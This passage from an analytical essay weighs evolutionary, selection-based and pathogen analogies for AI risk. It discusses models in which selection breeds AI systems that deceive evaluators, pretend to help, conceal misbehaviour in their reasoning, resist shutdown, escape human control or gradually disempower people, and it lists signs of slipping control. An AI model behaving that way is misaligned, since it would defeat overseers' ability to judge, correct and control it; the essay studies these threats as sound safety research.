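Critics reply that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the population's size. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbours, but also makes them fight over food. The gene spreads because carriers always leave more offspring than the animals around them. By the time every animal carries it, the fighting has cut everyone's offspring by 20%, so each animal leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as its ancestors did before the gene appeared. If the population was only just replacing itself before, it now shrinks by 12% a generation.

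People pass up easy ways to increase their share of the next generation. A man could have dozens of extra children by donating sperm, but very few men try.

Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans are not a failure by it. This is fair, because the fear about AI is of catastrophe, and eight billion people are hardly a catastrophe for human genes. He has shown that a mind's motives can differ from the measure that shaped it without a disastrous result, but not that this is likely. The lack of ruins from earlier species suggests that none of them built cities, so there has been only one trial. And, as he acknowledges, people could not be here to discuss it if their own species had died out.

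The outcome may also still change. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* doubts that people would keep DNA if another format suited them better. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* would not count the switch as a failure, because it argues that selection favours the inheritance of traits and that DNA is only what currently carries them. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, so on this view they are fairly well aligned with evolution.

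Evidence about an AI system can show whether it does what its developers want, but evolution has no intentions that could settle which description of its measure of success is right.

### The argument without evolution

A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates the worry without mentioning evolution. A good training score shows that a system did well but not how, so it is a poor guide to what the system will do in new conditions.

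Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a point for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things will get the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door. A cleaning robot that came to value sweeping dusty floors would also do well in training, but it would go wrong once it discovered that it could scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

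Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, objects that developers routinely succeed in training AI systems for very specific tasks. This success is good evidence about how systems behave in conditions that resemble training, but weaker evidence about how a system would behave with far more power than it had in training, which is the case that worries the pessimists.

This version of the argument is sounder than the one from evolution, but it doesn't predict that an agent will have many motives. An agent that wants only red things is as single-minded as one that wants only doors. Human evolution does suggest many motives, but Pope's objection weakens that inference too, because if human evolution is poor evidence that an AI will have the wrong goals, it is also poor evidence that an AI will have a mixture of goals.

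Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect proxies that doesn't depend on evolution. In a complicated environment, there are more proxies to choose from, and a system that values useful things for their own sake doesn't have to keep working out why they are useful. Avoiding that work matters less if the system has plenty of computing power. Language models also differ from early humans, who couldn't aim at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. A language model can learn from its training text what training is and how developers score their systems, so it is better placed than any early human to aim directly at the measure that shaped it.

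## Whether selection among AI systems would make them selfish

Human evolution can serve only as an analogy for AI training, but *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) claims that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that whatever traits helped AI systems to spread would become more common, even if most developers meant well and nobody gave a machine a bad objective.

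### Copying, variation and competition

Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal success in spreading. None requires DNA, and Hendrycks applies them to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. AI systems meet the conditions too, because companies adapt them for different jobs, build new versions from old ones and imitate whichever sell best.

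The traits that spread need not be good for people. Hendrycks imagines careful companies that tell their AI agents not to break the law, and careless ones that only tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the looser instruction has more options, and occasionally one of them is profitable, so its owner does better and competitors copy it. A company will also more readily switch off an AI that is easy to replace than one that runs half of its daily operations. Over time, the systems still running will tend to be the ones that are hard to switch off, even if none of them tried to be.

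Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's information to spread, often at the expense of others. Male lions that kill another male's cubs are selfish in this sense, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, even though the lions know nothing about genetics. An AI that does a job well enough to put somebody out of work is also selfish, even if it has no concept of a person. The prediction of selfish AI is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since a word processor that replaced typists would also qualify. His more alarming prediction is that the most successful agents will deceive people, resist being switched off and gather power, because doing so would help them spread.

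### Whether a paperclip maximiser would survive

In an appendix, Hendrycks contrasts this picture with a cluster of older beliefs about AI risk. These are some of the differences:

| Older view | Hendrycks's view |
|---|---|
| An advanced AI is like an optimiser | Advanced AIs are like living things |
| AIs will mean to disempower people | AIs can act selfishly whether or not they mean to |
| Only the AI in the leading laboratory matters | Many AIs act in the world at once |
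| A fanatical optimiser destroys humanity | Evolutionary forces wear humanity down |
| An agent takes its objective to the extreme | Going to extremes can make an agent less fit |

He complains that earlier writers considered only the limits set by physics and computing power and forgot about rivals. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to compete with AI systems that were not limited to that goal, and he expects it to do badly.

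Suppose an AI that reinvests all its resources doubles them every round, while the paperclip machine uses a tenth of its resources to make paperclips and reinvests the rest, so it grows only 1.8-fold. If both start with the same amount, the paperclip machine has about 12% as much as its rival after 20 rounds and about 0.5% after 50. On this account, the single-minded machine is less dangerous than a population of ordinary, useful systems that gradually push people aside.

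However, this calculation only counts against an impatient machine. A paperclip maximiser that planned ahead and had no time limit would reinvest everything, as its rivals do, and make no paperclips until it had beaten them, so it would lose no ground. Competition removes agents that spend resources on their goals too early, but it gives an agent that cares only about spreading no advantage over a patient paperclip maximiser.

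Hendrycks makes the good point that an agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that gives some away to create helpers, and that an agent may spread its information further by sacrificing itself for near-copies. He also notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators. Selection therefore doesn't always favour the survival and resources that instrumental convergence would lead us to expect.

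### Dogs, cats and airlines

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so meekness and obedience spread. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then drawing a conclusion that follows only when nobody is choosing.

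An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems qualified when Boudry and Friederich were writing, because people decided what to build and release. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 because of those decisions, not because GPT-4 had competed and reproduced in the wild. But domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select whichever AI was best at killing.

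The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for an AI that has its own survival as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. Selection produces this goal when systems that fight for their own survival leave more copies. But when customers and regulators do the selecting, a system that fights its owner should leave fewer copies. An AI that takes someone's job because an employer prefers it is selfish by Hendrycks's definition but not by Boudry and Friederich's.

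They also doubt that selection among AI systems could build up complicated traits as it does in nature. Such traits usually require many small changes passed from parent to offspring. Engineers make large changes with some idea of the results. They also borrow freely from competitors, so AI systems have no clear family tree.

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that companies under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them in business, so it matters little whether we call their choices artificial or natural. People may also come to depend on a system so heavily that they can no longer select against it.

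In reply, Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition. When the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, the legal settlements helped bankrupt it. But airline passengers have an interest in safety because they are on the plane. When an AI agent breaks the law without getting caught, its owner profits and somebody else suffers, so the owner has no reason to switch to a more honest product. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because accidents harm outsiders and safety depends more on regulation.

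Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it can go wrong in far more ways and engineers don't understand its inner workings. They answer that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes. This is fair, but their example of what could go wrong is a poisonous potato. People discover that sort of mistake when somebody falls ill, whereas an AI with a hidden fault might behave perfectly until it no longer had to.

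An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For selection to create the trait gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and reacting. This is a sound criticism of the evolutionary argument. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because an AI could have reason to hide any goal its makers would reject, including making paperclips, and Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper.

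### Breeding deception by accident

Whether developers would notice is crucial. They might breed the wrong trait even while keeping full control of copying, according to a mathematical model by Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives. That amount is the design's fitness. Mutations in living things are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that hardly resembles it. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree on which no line of descent returns to an earlier point.

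The growth of a line of programs depends on the fitness of all its generations multiplied together. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 2. Over ten generations, the first line multiplies by 3 and the second by 2⁹, or 512. In the long run, skill at designing good successors matters far more than immediate success.

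Fitness doesn't have to rise, since the model allows AI systems to design worse and worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. These copies preserve the fitness the population has already achieved.

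He then supposes that fitness has two parts, real ability and skill at deceiving the people who evaluate it. For example, ability might earn a program up to 10 points and deception up to 3. If the parts add together and evolve independently, average fitness approaches 13 under the same two conditions, and a program can reach 13 only with the maximum of both. The evaluators reward deception whenever it works on them, even though they never wanted it.

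This is a serious problem for the comparison with dogs, because it arises under complete domestication. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to performance on well-defined tasks, without human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from being good at fooling people. He also warns that high average fitness is no protection if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe.

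The result depends on the convenient assumptions that deception doesn't make the programs less capable and that its reward never changes, which means the evaluators never get better at spotting it. Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out how AI systems and people react to each other. If evaluators regularly caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, deception could lower fitness instead of raising it.

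### When helping people pays

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management, presents a model in which people do react. Lo and Zhao think AI systems increasingly meet the conditions for natural selection, citing, among other support, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They ask when selection would favour systems that help people.

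Their population consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share a way of behaving, such as copies of one company's model, form a lineage. A self-directed instance puts all its resources into making more copies. An aligned instance spends part of its resources on a service to people. Even if this service makes humanity richer and better able to support AI, every lineage benefits, including those that did nothing. General goodwill therefore gives the helpful lineage no advantage over its rivals.

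Shared failures can lead selection to favour helpful AI systems. Instances in a lineage often run on the same software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them at once. If people prefer to restore the instances that helped them, a helpful lineage is more likely to survive such a fault.

For example, suppose a failure occurs in one generation out of 20. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.8. In a generation with a failure, people restore every helpful instance, so each leaves 1 copy, and they let the self-directed ones disappear. The table shows how many copies per starting instance a large lineage would have after 20 generations with exactly one failure.

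| Share of instances that help | Copies per original instance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 25% | 81,000 |
| 50% | 99,000 |
| 75% | 89,000 |
| All | 71,000 |

The best lineage is half helpful and half self-directed. Lo and Zhao prove a general formula for the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours when people restore instances but offer no other reward:

share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

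Any result below 0 counts as 0, and any above 1 counts as 1. The chance of a failure is p, and c is the fraction of an instance's resources that it gives up by helping. People restore a helpful instance with probability s, which must be above 1/2, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's ability to restore an instance is a, and people's ability is h.

In the example, p/c is 0.05/0.10, which gives the 50% in the table. The favoured share drops to 38% if people restore the wrong instances one time in ten, and to zero if they restore the right ones less than about 74% of the time. Once the lineage can restore itself about 53% as well as people can, the share is zero however accurate people are.

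A lineage that is half helpful differs from a mind with two motives. Mixing benefits the lineage because its instances choose separately, so there are always some that help. If they all acted together, selection would nearly always favour a lineage that always helped or one that never did. A pure optimiser could also work out the value of the insurance for itself, and help for exactly as long as it needed people.

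Lo and Zhao describe several ways that need could disappear. A lineage could put resources into restoring itself, and once this protects it better than helping people does, for the same resources, selection eliminates helpfulness. The AI population could also outgrow people's capacity to restore it, leaving less help for each instance. And people might stop checking which systems had helped, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. The last argument treats checking as an inherited human trait. Lo and Zhao admit that institutions complicate this, and a government could pay inspectors.

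Some helpfulness may not be enough to save people. In the model, helpful behaviour makes the human population grow and self-directed behaviour makes it shrink, and selection can settle on a mixture that does more harm than good. However, under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI systems that depend entirely on people to restore them cannot drive humanity to extinction, because each failure damages them more as the number of people falls.

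### Penalties that favour pretence

People could also limit the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which helping reduces an instance's copies by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the instances that neither pretend nor escape. The figures below show the number of copies relative to that of an unpenalised self-directed instance.

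| Penalty for seeming self-directed | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of copies | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% of copies | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% of copies | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real helpfulness wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A milder penalty isn't worth avoiding, and a harsher one favours pretence because evaluators sometimes punish genuine helpers by mistake but never catch a good pretender. Lo and Zhao cite a similar result from a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which developers strongly penalised misbehaviour that showed in a model's written reasoning during training and the model learned to conceal it.

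Helpfulness that people enforce among AI systems may disappear once they stop enforcing it. If helping makes instances leave 5% fewer successors each generation and brings no reward, the ratio of helpful to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 generations. Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

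### When selection would turn wild

Boudry and Friederich would worry if AI systems "went feral", as escaped farm animals do when they start to breed on their own. The systems would have to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and compete for resources such as computing time and money. Their copies would also have to differ from one another. This could happen by accident or because somebody arranged it. Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to reproduce. They agree with Hendrycks that such a contest would probably produce dominant, selfish machines and put human societies in grave danger.

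They suspect that really intelligent systems would escape blind selection by planning their own successors. That might spare the machines a wasteful struggle, but it wouldn't protect people, because the successors would serve whatever goals the planners had.

Wild selection would also undermine one of Heylighen's reasons for confidence. Living things must constantly maintain and repair themselves or die, and he argues that natural selection turned this need into a drive to survive. Language models produce things for other people's purposes and have no such drive. But if they lack it because they never had to maintain themselves, a population of systems that had to do so could acquire it through selection, as animals did.

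Selfishness could spread very quickly among AI systems if generations are short. Suppose one system in a million is selfish, and selfish systems leave 5% more copies per generation than the others. They would become as common as the others after about 283 generations. Lo and Zhao estimate that a cycle of training and release takes between three months and a year. Even with three-month cycles, the spread would take about 70 years and give developers many chances to intervene. If systems copied themselves every hour, it would take about 12 days. Hendrycks expects AI generations to pass in minutes, which is plausible only for systems that copy or redesign themselves with little human involvement.

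The change from domesticated to wild selection could also be gradual. A company might let an AI design its successor and then approve a design that nobody there could properly judge. The company would still control copying on paper, but its position would be more like that of a cat owner than a dog breeder. Several signs would show control slipping:

- Copies run on computers that nobody assigned to them, or earn the money to pay for their own computing.
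- Systems recover from failures or shutdowns without human help, which is the ability that removes the reason to be helpful in Lo and Zhao's model.
- Systems that impress human evaluators gain ground even though they do no better on objective tests, as Harris's model predicts when deception pays.
- Companies find a dangerous fault in a popular system and keep running it because their customers can't manage without it.

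Investigators could look for the first two in computing and payment records. To check for the third, they would need to compare human ratings with test results over several generations of models. The last would be the hardest for outsiders to establish, because a company may have good commercial reasons not to disclose the fault or its customers' dependence.

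## Pathogens: harm without motives

Viruses, fungi and other pathogens have undergone selection for billions of years, whereas selection among AI systems that copy themselves is still largely hypothetical. A virus has no feelings, goals or plans, but it can still kill. LeCun made this point in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* to argue that people could destroy even a superintelligent machine.

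The remark also weakens LeCun's case. He and Zador had argued that machines without an evolved wish to dominate have no reason to harm anybody, but a virus has no reason to harm anybody either. LeCun could answer that a virus is dangerous only because natural selection shaped it to enter living cells and get them to copy it, and that AI systems have no such history. This is a fair answer, but it means that lacking bad motives is not enough to make something safe. We also have to know what makes it effective at doing harm and what limits that harm. Biologists have worked out a good deal of this for pathogens.

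### Why diseases don't keep getting deadlier

Anderson and May (1982) complained in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites* that most textbooks repeated, without evidence, an old theory that pathogens become harmless given enough time. *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* traces the theory to the pathologist Theobald Smith, who reasoned that strains which kill their hosts do badly because they need those hosts to spread. If that were always true, it would be reassuring about anything that depends on people.

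Biologists now usually start from a trade-off. A pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host is more likely to reach other hosts, but it also kills its host sooner and so has less time to spread. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, describe the standard model. Virulence, v, is the rate at which the disease kills infected hosts. Infections end in other ways, such as recovery, at a rate m, so the average infection lasts 1/(m + v). If b(v) is the rate at which an infected host infects others, the number of new infections it causes is proportional to

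b(v)/(m + v)

In the simplest case, where a host carries only one strain at a time, the strain with the highest value replaces the others.

For example, suppose m is 0.1 per day and an infected animal infects 2√v others per day. Because of the square root, each increase in virulence adds less to transmission than the last.

| Virulence v (per day) | New infections per day | Average length in days | Total new infections | Share of infections that kill |
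|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 91% |

The mildest strain dies out because each infection leads, on average, to fewer than one new infection. The deadliest strain spreads ten times as fast as the second, but its hosts survive only about a tenth as long, so it causes no more infections in total. The strain that kills half of its hosts outcompetes the others.

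The same reasoning applies whenever transmission grows as v to the power c, with c below 1. Raising v by 1% raises transmission by about c%. It also raises the rate at which infections end by about v/(m + v)%, and v/(m + v) is the share of infections that kill. A slightly deadlier strain gains more from faster transmission than it loses from shorter infections only while that share is below c, so selection settles where a fraction c of infections is fatal. In the table, transmission grows as the square root of v, so c is 0.5 and half of infections are fatal.

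This limit can still be very bad for the host. If c is 0.01, one infection in a hundred is fatal, and if c is 0.9, nine in ten are. The formula has no term for the host's welfare, so the limit isn't restraint. A living host matters only because a dead one stops spreading the disease. If infections ended twice as fast for reasons other than the disease killing the host, the winning v would double, because keeping a host alive adds less transmission when the infection will soon end anyway.

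The limit also depends on diminishing returns, because if c were 1 or more, a deadlier strain would always spread better. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* makes the same point, and adds that few studies have tested what shape the relationship between virulence and transmission takes in real diseases.

The evidence for a trade-off between deadliness and transmission is thin. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* traces some of the earliest evidence to a rabbit virus, but Cressler and colleagues report that few experiments measure the quantities in the theory. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* explains that if deadliness and transmission could evolve separately, a virus would do best by spreading quickly and killing nobody. The model therefore explains well how a pathogen's dependence on its host could limit harm, but it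 is a poor basis for predicting how deadly a particular disease will become.

One of the theory's predictions is much better supported. Parasites that pass from parent to offspring should be milder, because they spread only if their host survives and breeds. Cressler and colleagues find strong support for this, including a comparison of worms that live on fig wasps. The worms that spread more often between unrelated wasps did more damage to their hosts' reproduction. Dependence on a host can thus make a parasite fairly mild, but how mild depends on whether the parasite needs its host to breed or only to stay alive a little longer.

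### When a disease can outlast its victims

Even a very deadly disease usually dies out before it destroys a species. In the example above, each infection with the most successful strain leads to 3.2 others while hosts are plentiful. If the disease spreads less easily as hosts become scarcer, each infection leads to fewer than one other once fewer than about a third of the hosts are left, and the outbreak fades. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005) notes that in the simplest models the parasite always dies out before its host.

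Extinctions from disease seem to be uncommon. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a count that attributed only 31 of 833 extinctions to infectious disease. They think the true number is higher, because the evidence tends to disappear with the species. For example, two native rat species on Christmas Island died out within about a decade of the arrival of black rats in 1899. Researchers could link the extinctions to a parasite of black rats only because museums happened to have native rats from before and after the invasion, and only the later specimens carried traces of the parasite.

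The limit doesn't apply if the pathogen can survive without the species it is killing. The chytrid fungus infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and can stop their hearts by upsetting their salt balance. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues concluded in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019) that the fungus had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, about 6.5% of all known amphibians. They classed 90 of these as extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. The declines peaked in the 1980s, more than a decade before scientists identified the fungus in 1998. Of the 292 surviving species with known population trends, only 60 showed signs of recovery, most of them small.

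Scheele and colleagues attribute the damage partly to the fungus's wide range of hosts and its ability to survive in the environment. In the mountains of California, the Pacific chorus frog seems unaffected by the disease while neighbouring species collapse. Reeder, Pessier and Vredenburg (2012), in *A Reservoir Species for the Emerging Amphibian Pathogen Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, investigated whether this frog is a reservoir, a host that keeps a pathogen circulating without suffering much itself. *Drosophila melanogaster as a model arthropod carrier for the amphibian chytrid fungus* raises the possibility that animals other than amphibians also carry the fungus, which would help to explain why it has not faded out as frogs disappeared. Where such reservoirs exist, the last frogs of a vulnerable species can keep catching the disease however few remain.

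Other biologists have disputed the count of 501. Lambert et al. (2020) tried to reproduce the strength of evidence for each species from the published data and got a different answer for more than half of them. Many species dropped from several lines of evidence to only an expert's opinion. Scheele and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”* (2020) that the critics had relied on four columns of a table and ignored much of the evidence in 454 cited references. They added that the critics' method cast doubt on some of the best-documented declines, such as the collapse of salamanders in northern Europe.

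Lambert and colleagues were right to want a count that others could check, and the exact number is less certain than it first looked. But they also wrote that the disease has "irrefutably harmed amphibians". The comparison with AI doesn't depend on whether the total is 501, because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that a pathogen with several hosts can devastate one of them.

### A cancer that spreads by biting

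The Tasmanian devil, a meat-eating marsupial about the size of a small dog, faces a contagious cancer with no known reservoir. Living cancer cells pass from one devil to another, mainly through bites during mating or fights over food. Once a tumour is visible, the devil usually dies within six months. *Transmission dynamics of Tasmanian devil facial tumor disease* (McCallum, Jones and colleagues, 2009) states that the total population had fallen by more than 60% since the disease was first reported in 1996.

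Contrary to expectation, the contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils did not fade out as its only host became scarce. At one site, the number of devils had fallen by up to 90% in 12 years, and more than half of the two- to three-year-olds still had tumours. This seems to be because devils still meet and bite each other when there are few of them.

Suppose a healthy Tasmanian devil is bitten ten times a year and half of the devils around it have tumours. About five of those bites come from diseased animals. If the population falls by 90% but devils still seek each other out to mate, the number stays at about five. If they bit only the devils they happened to run into, it would fall to about half a bite a year. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) describe it as well known that an epidemic can drive its host extinct when the number of contacts stays constant.

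The cancer has not yet driven Tasmanian devils extinct. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, an earlier article on the devils, reports no known case of a pathogen with a single host species wiping out that species. In 2024, McCallum and colleagues reported that devils can mount an immune response to the tumours and that genes related to resistance have evolved rapidly. Still, the cancer shows that a pathogen's complete dependence on its host does not guarantee the host's safety. If the last devil died, the cancer would die too, but tumour cells can't foresee this, and natural selection doesn't favour cells for sparing devils that other tumours will need later.

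### Spiegelman's shrinking molecules

In the 1960s, the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues tested what selection does when copying speed is almost all that matters. They took RNA, the molecule that carries the genes of some viruses, from a virus that infects bacteria and put it in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. They then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube, shortening the time between moves to favour molecules that finished copying early.

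After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length. A shorter molecule takes less time to copy. If copying time is proportional to length, a molecule one-sixth as long can double six times while the original doubles once, producing 64 copies instead of two. The lost parts had helped the virus infect bacteria and make new virus particles, which the RNA didn't need to do in a tube where Spiegelman supplied everything needed for copying.

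The genes for infection disappeared because they took time to copy and added nothing to the measure of success, although nobody penalised them. This is a physical counterpart to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about objectives that leave things out. An AI system under similarly narrow pressure might lose its good behaviour in the same way, if that behaviour took effort or resources and nobody rewarded it.

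But the experiment also gives some support to doubts that narrow optimisation produces dangerous things. The winning RNA could no longer infect a bacterium, and it depended entirely on enzyme supplied by the laboratory. Narrow selection removed abilities as readily as it would have removed safeguards. However, a system that had to earn money or win wars in the open world would be under pressure to keep a much wider range of abilities, so we shouldn't expect it to become as helpless as Spiegelman's molecules.

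### Whether AI's dependence on people protects them

If dependence limits the harm that pathogens do, it might also protect people from AI. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make an argument of this kind in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023). They first argue that a species does not need superior intelligence to destroy another. The spread of land plants in the Late Devonian period, hundreds of millions of years ago, changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of which were probably more intelligent than plants.

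In their account, one species drives another to extinction in three ways: by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or habitat it needs. They argue that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI systems with energy, chips and networks, so the two don't compete. AI can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many power-hungry data centres to build. A superintelligence would presumably realise that it needs people, much as people need plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity.

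The plant example shows that a species needs neither intelligence nor ill will to do enormous damage, but not that intelligence makes a species less dangerous. Richards and colleagues themselves mention that humans caused the extinctions people usually cite as cases of a more intelligent species destroying a less intelligent one.

Their list of three causes also leaves out disease. A fungus that feeds on frogs could perhaps count as over-consumption, but people unknowingly carried it around the world, largely through the amphibian trade. Something that can't travel by itself can still reach every continent if people have their own reasons for moving things around, and they have many reasons to install AI systems.

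The argument from dependence is better, and it is more convincing for a superintelligence than for a tumour, because a machine that could plan would understand that killing the people who ran its power stations would also destroy the machine. Pathogens still suggest several ways this protection could fall short.

The chytrid fungus needs hosts, but it doesn't need any particular species of frog. An AI system might likewise need workers without needing everybody. Suppose 50 million people, less than 1% of humanity, could keep the mines, power stations and chip factories running. They would also need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the total would be much larger, but it wouldn't necessarily include everyone.

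Being needed also doesn't give anyone control. Dairy farmers depend on their cows and keep them alive, but the cows have no say in how the farm is run. A machine that kept humanity alive as a workforce would still cause a catastrophe in the broader sense, because people would permanently lose their power.

A machine with robots to mine metal and repair power lines would depend less on people, just as a fungus that survives in pond water depends less on living frogs. Richards and colleagues accept that if the whole chain from mining to data centres were automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous and kill them. In 2023 they expected such automation to take a long time, because robotics was advancing far more slowly than software. They regard each major step towards it as a point at which people could intervene.

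These checkpoints give people a better chance to intervene than they have with a disease nobody has noticed. An automated chip factory is hard to hide, and people still build and maintain most of what AI systems run on. But a company that automates a mine to save money will be making what looks to everyone involved like an ordinary business decision. The checkpoints help only if somebody has the authority to halt the process at one of them and a reason to think that this step is different from the last.

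A machine could also persuade people to take those steps. Richards and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies now train staff to spot fraudulent emails. This is sensible advice for today's scams but a weak defence against the machine they assume for the sake of argument, which is better than people at almost every mental task.

### What a pathogen cannot do

Pathogens became good at exploiting their hosts through copying and selection, a mechanism that a dangerous AI need not share. A virus has to copy itself to do harm, while Bostrom's paperclip machine could ruin the Earth without making a second machine.

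Viruses reproduce inside the people they harm, so they need living hosts to spread. This trade-off between deadliness and spread stops diseases from becoming ever deadlier. It would not restrain the paperclip machine, which would gain nothing by leaving people alive once it could manage without their labour.

Pathogens also respond to defences only after those defences are in place. If people isolate the sick, a strain that spreads before symptoms appear may become more common, but no virus can plan for the isolation in advance or deliberately appear harmless until it ends. McCallum and colleagues recommend keeping a healthy "insurance population" of Tasmanian devils away from the wild ones. This should work because the cancer cannot search for those devils, as an agent whose plan required the death of every devil would.

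## How single-minded AI systems are in practice

Unlike pathogens, language models can plan, and companies now run them as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers can therefore test how closely real systems resemble a pure optimiser, rather than argue from analogy. A pure optimiser would push its goal past any sensible limit, sacrifice whatever the goal left out and treat rules as obstacles. Experiments have found this behaviour in some models under particular conditions, but they have not found a model that behaves this way in everything it does.

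### Learning from people

Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that language models have roughly humanlike goals because they learn by imitating human text. They describe older arguments about AI risk as treating a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. Imitation makes the draw far from random. If the older arguments were right, one would also expect a machine that reasoned much better to maximise more. Language models have become excellent reasoners, but Salib and Goldstein see no sign that they maximise anything.

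This impression comes from watching chatbots rather than from measurement, but some people who worry a great deal about AI share it. Evan Hubinger, who introduced the maze example of an agent that learns to pursue red things, now works at Anthropic. His post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what an average person would want, he would probably choose Claude, though he remains very worried about future systems.

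Salib and Goldstein also worry that language models' humanlike goals could drift as developers expand a further stage of training called reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts many problems, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more common. In mathematics, for example, the grader may check only the final answer, so training can reinforce a line of thought that no person would have written. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that strike people as alien.

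They add that a humanlike AI could still be dangerous, since people fight wars over scarce resources. That danger has little to do with single-mindedness. Researchers can test their account of training, though. If imitation makes models humanlike and reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, models should become more single-minded as reinforcement learning continues.

### Scattered mistakes and consistent ones

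An AI that single-mindedly pursued the wrong goal would make the same kind of mistake again and again, whereas an AI with no stable goal would fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study how models fail. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

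Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a question is 10:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
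| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

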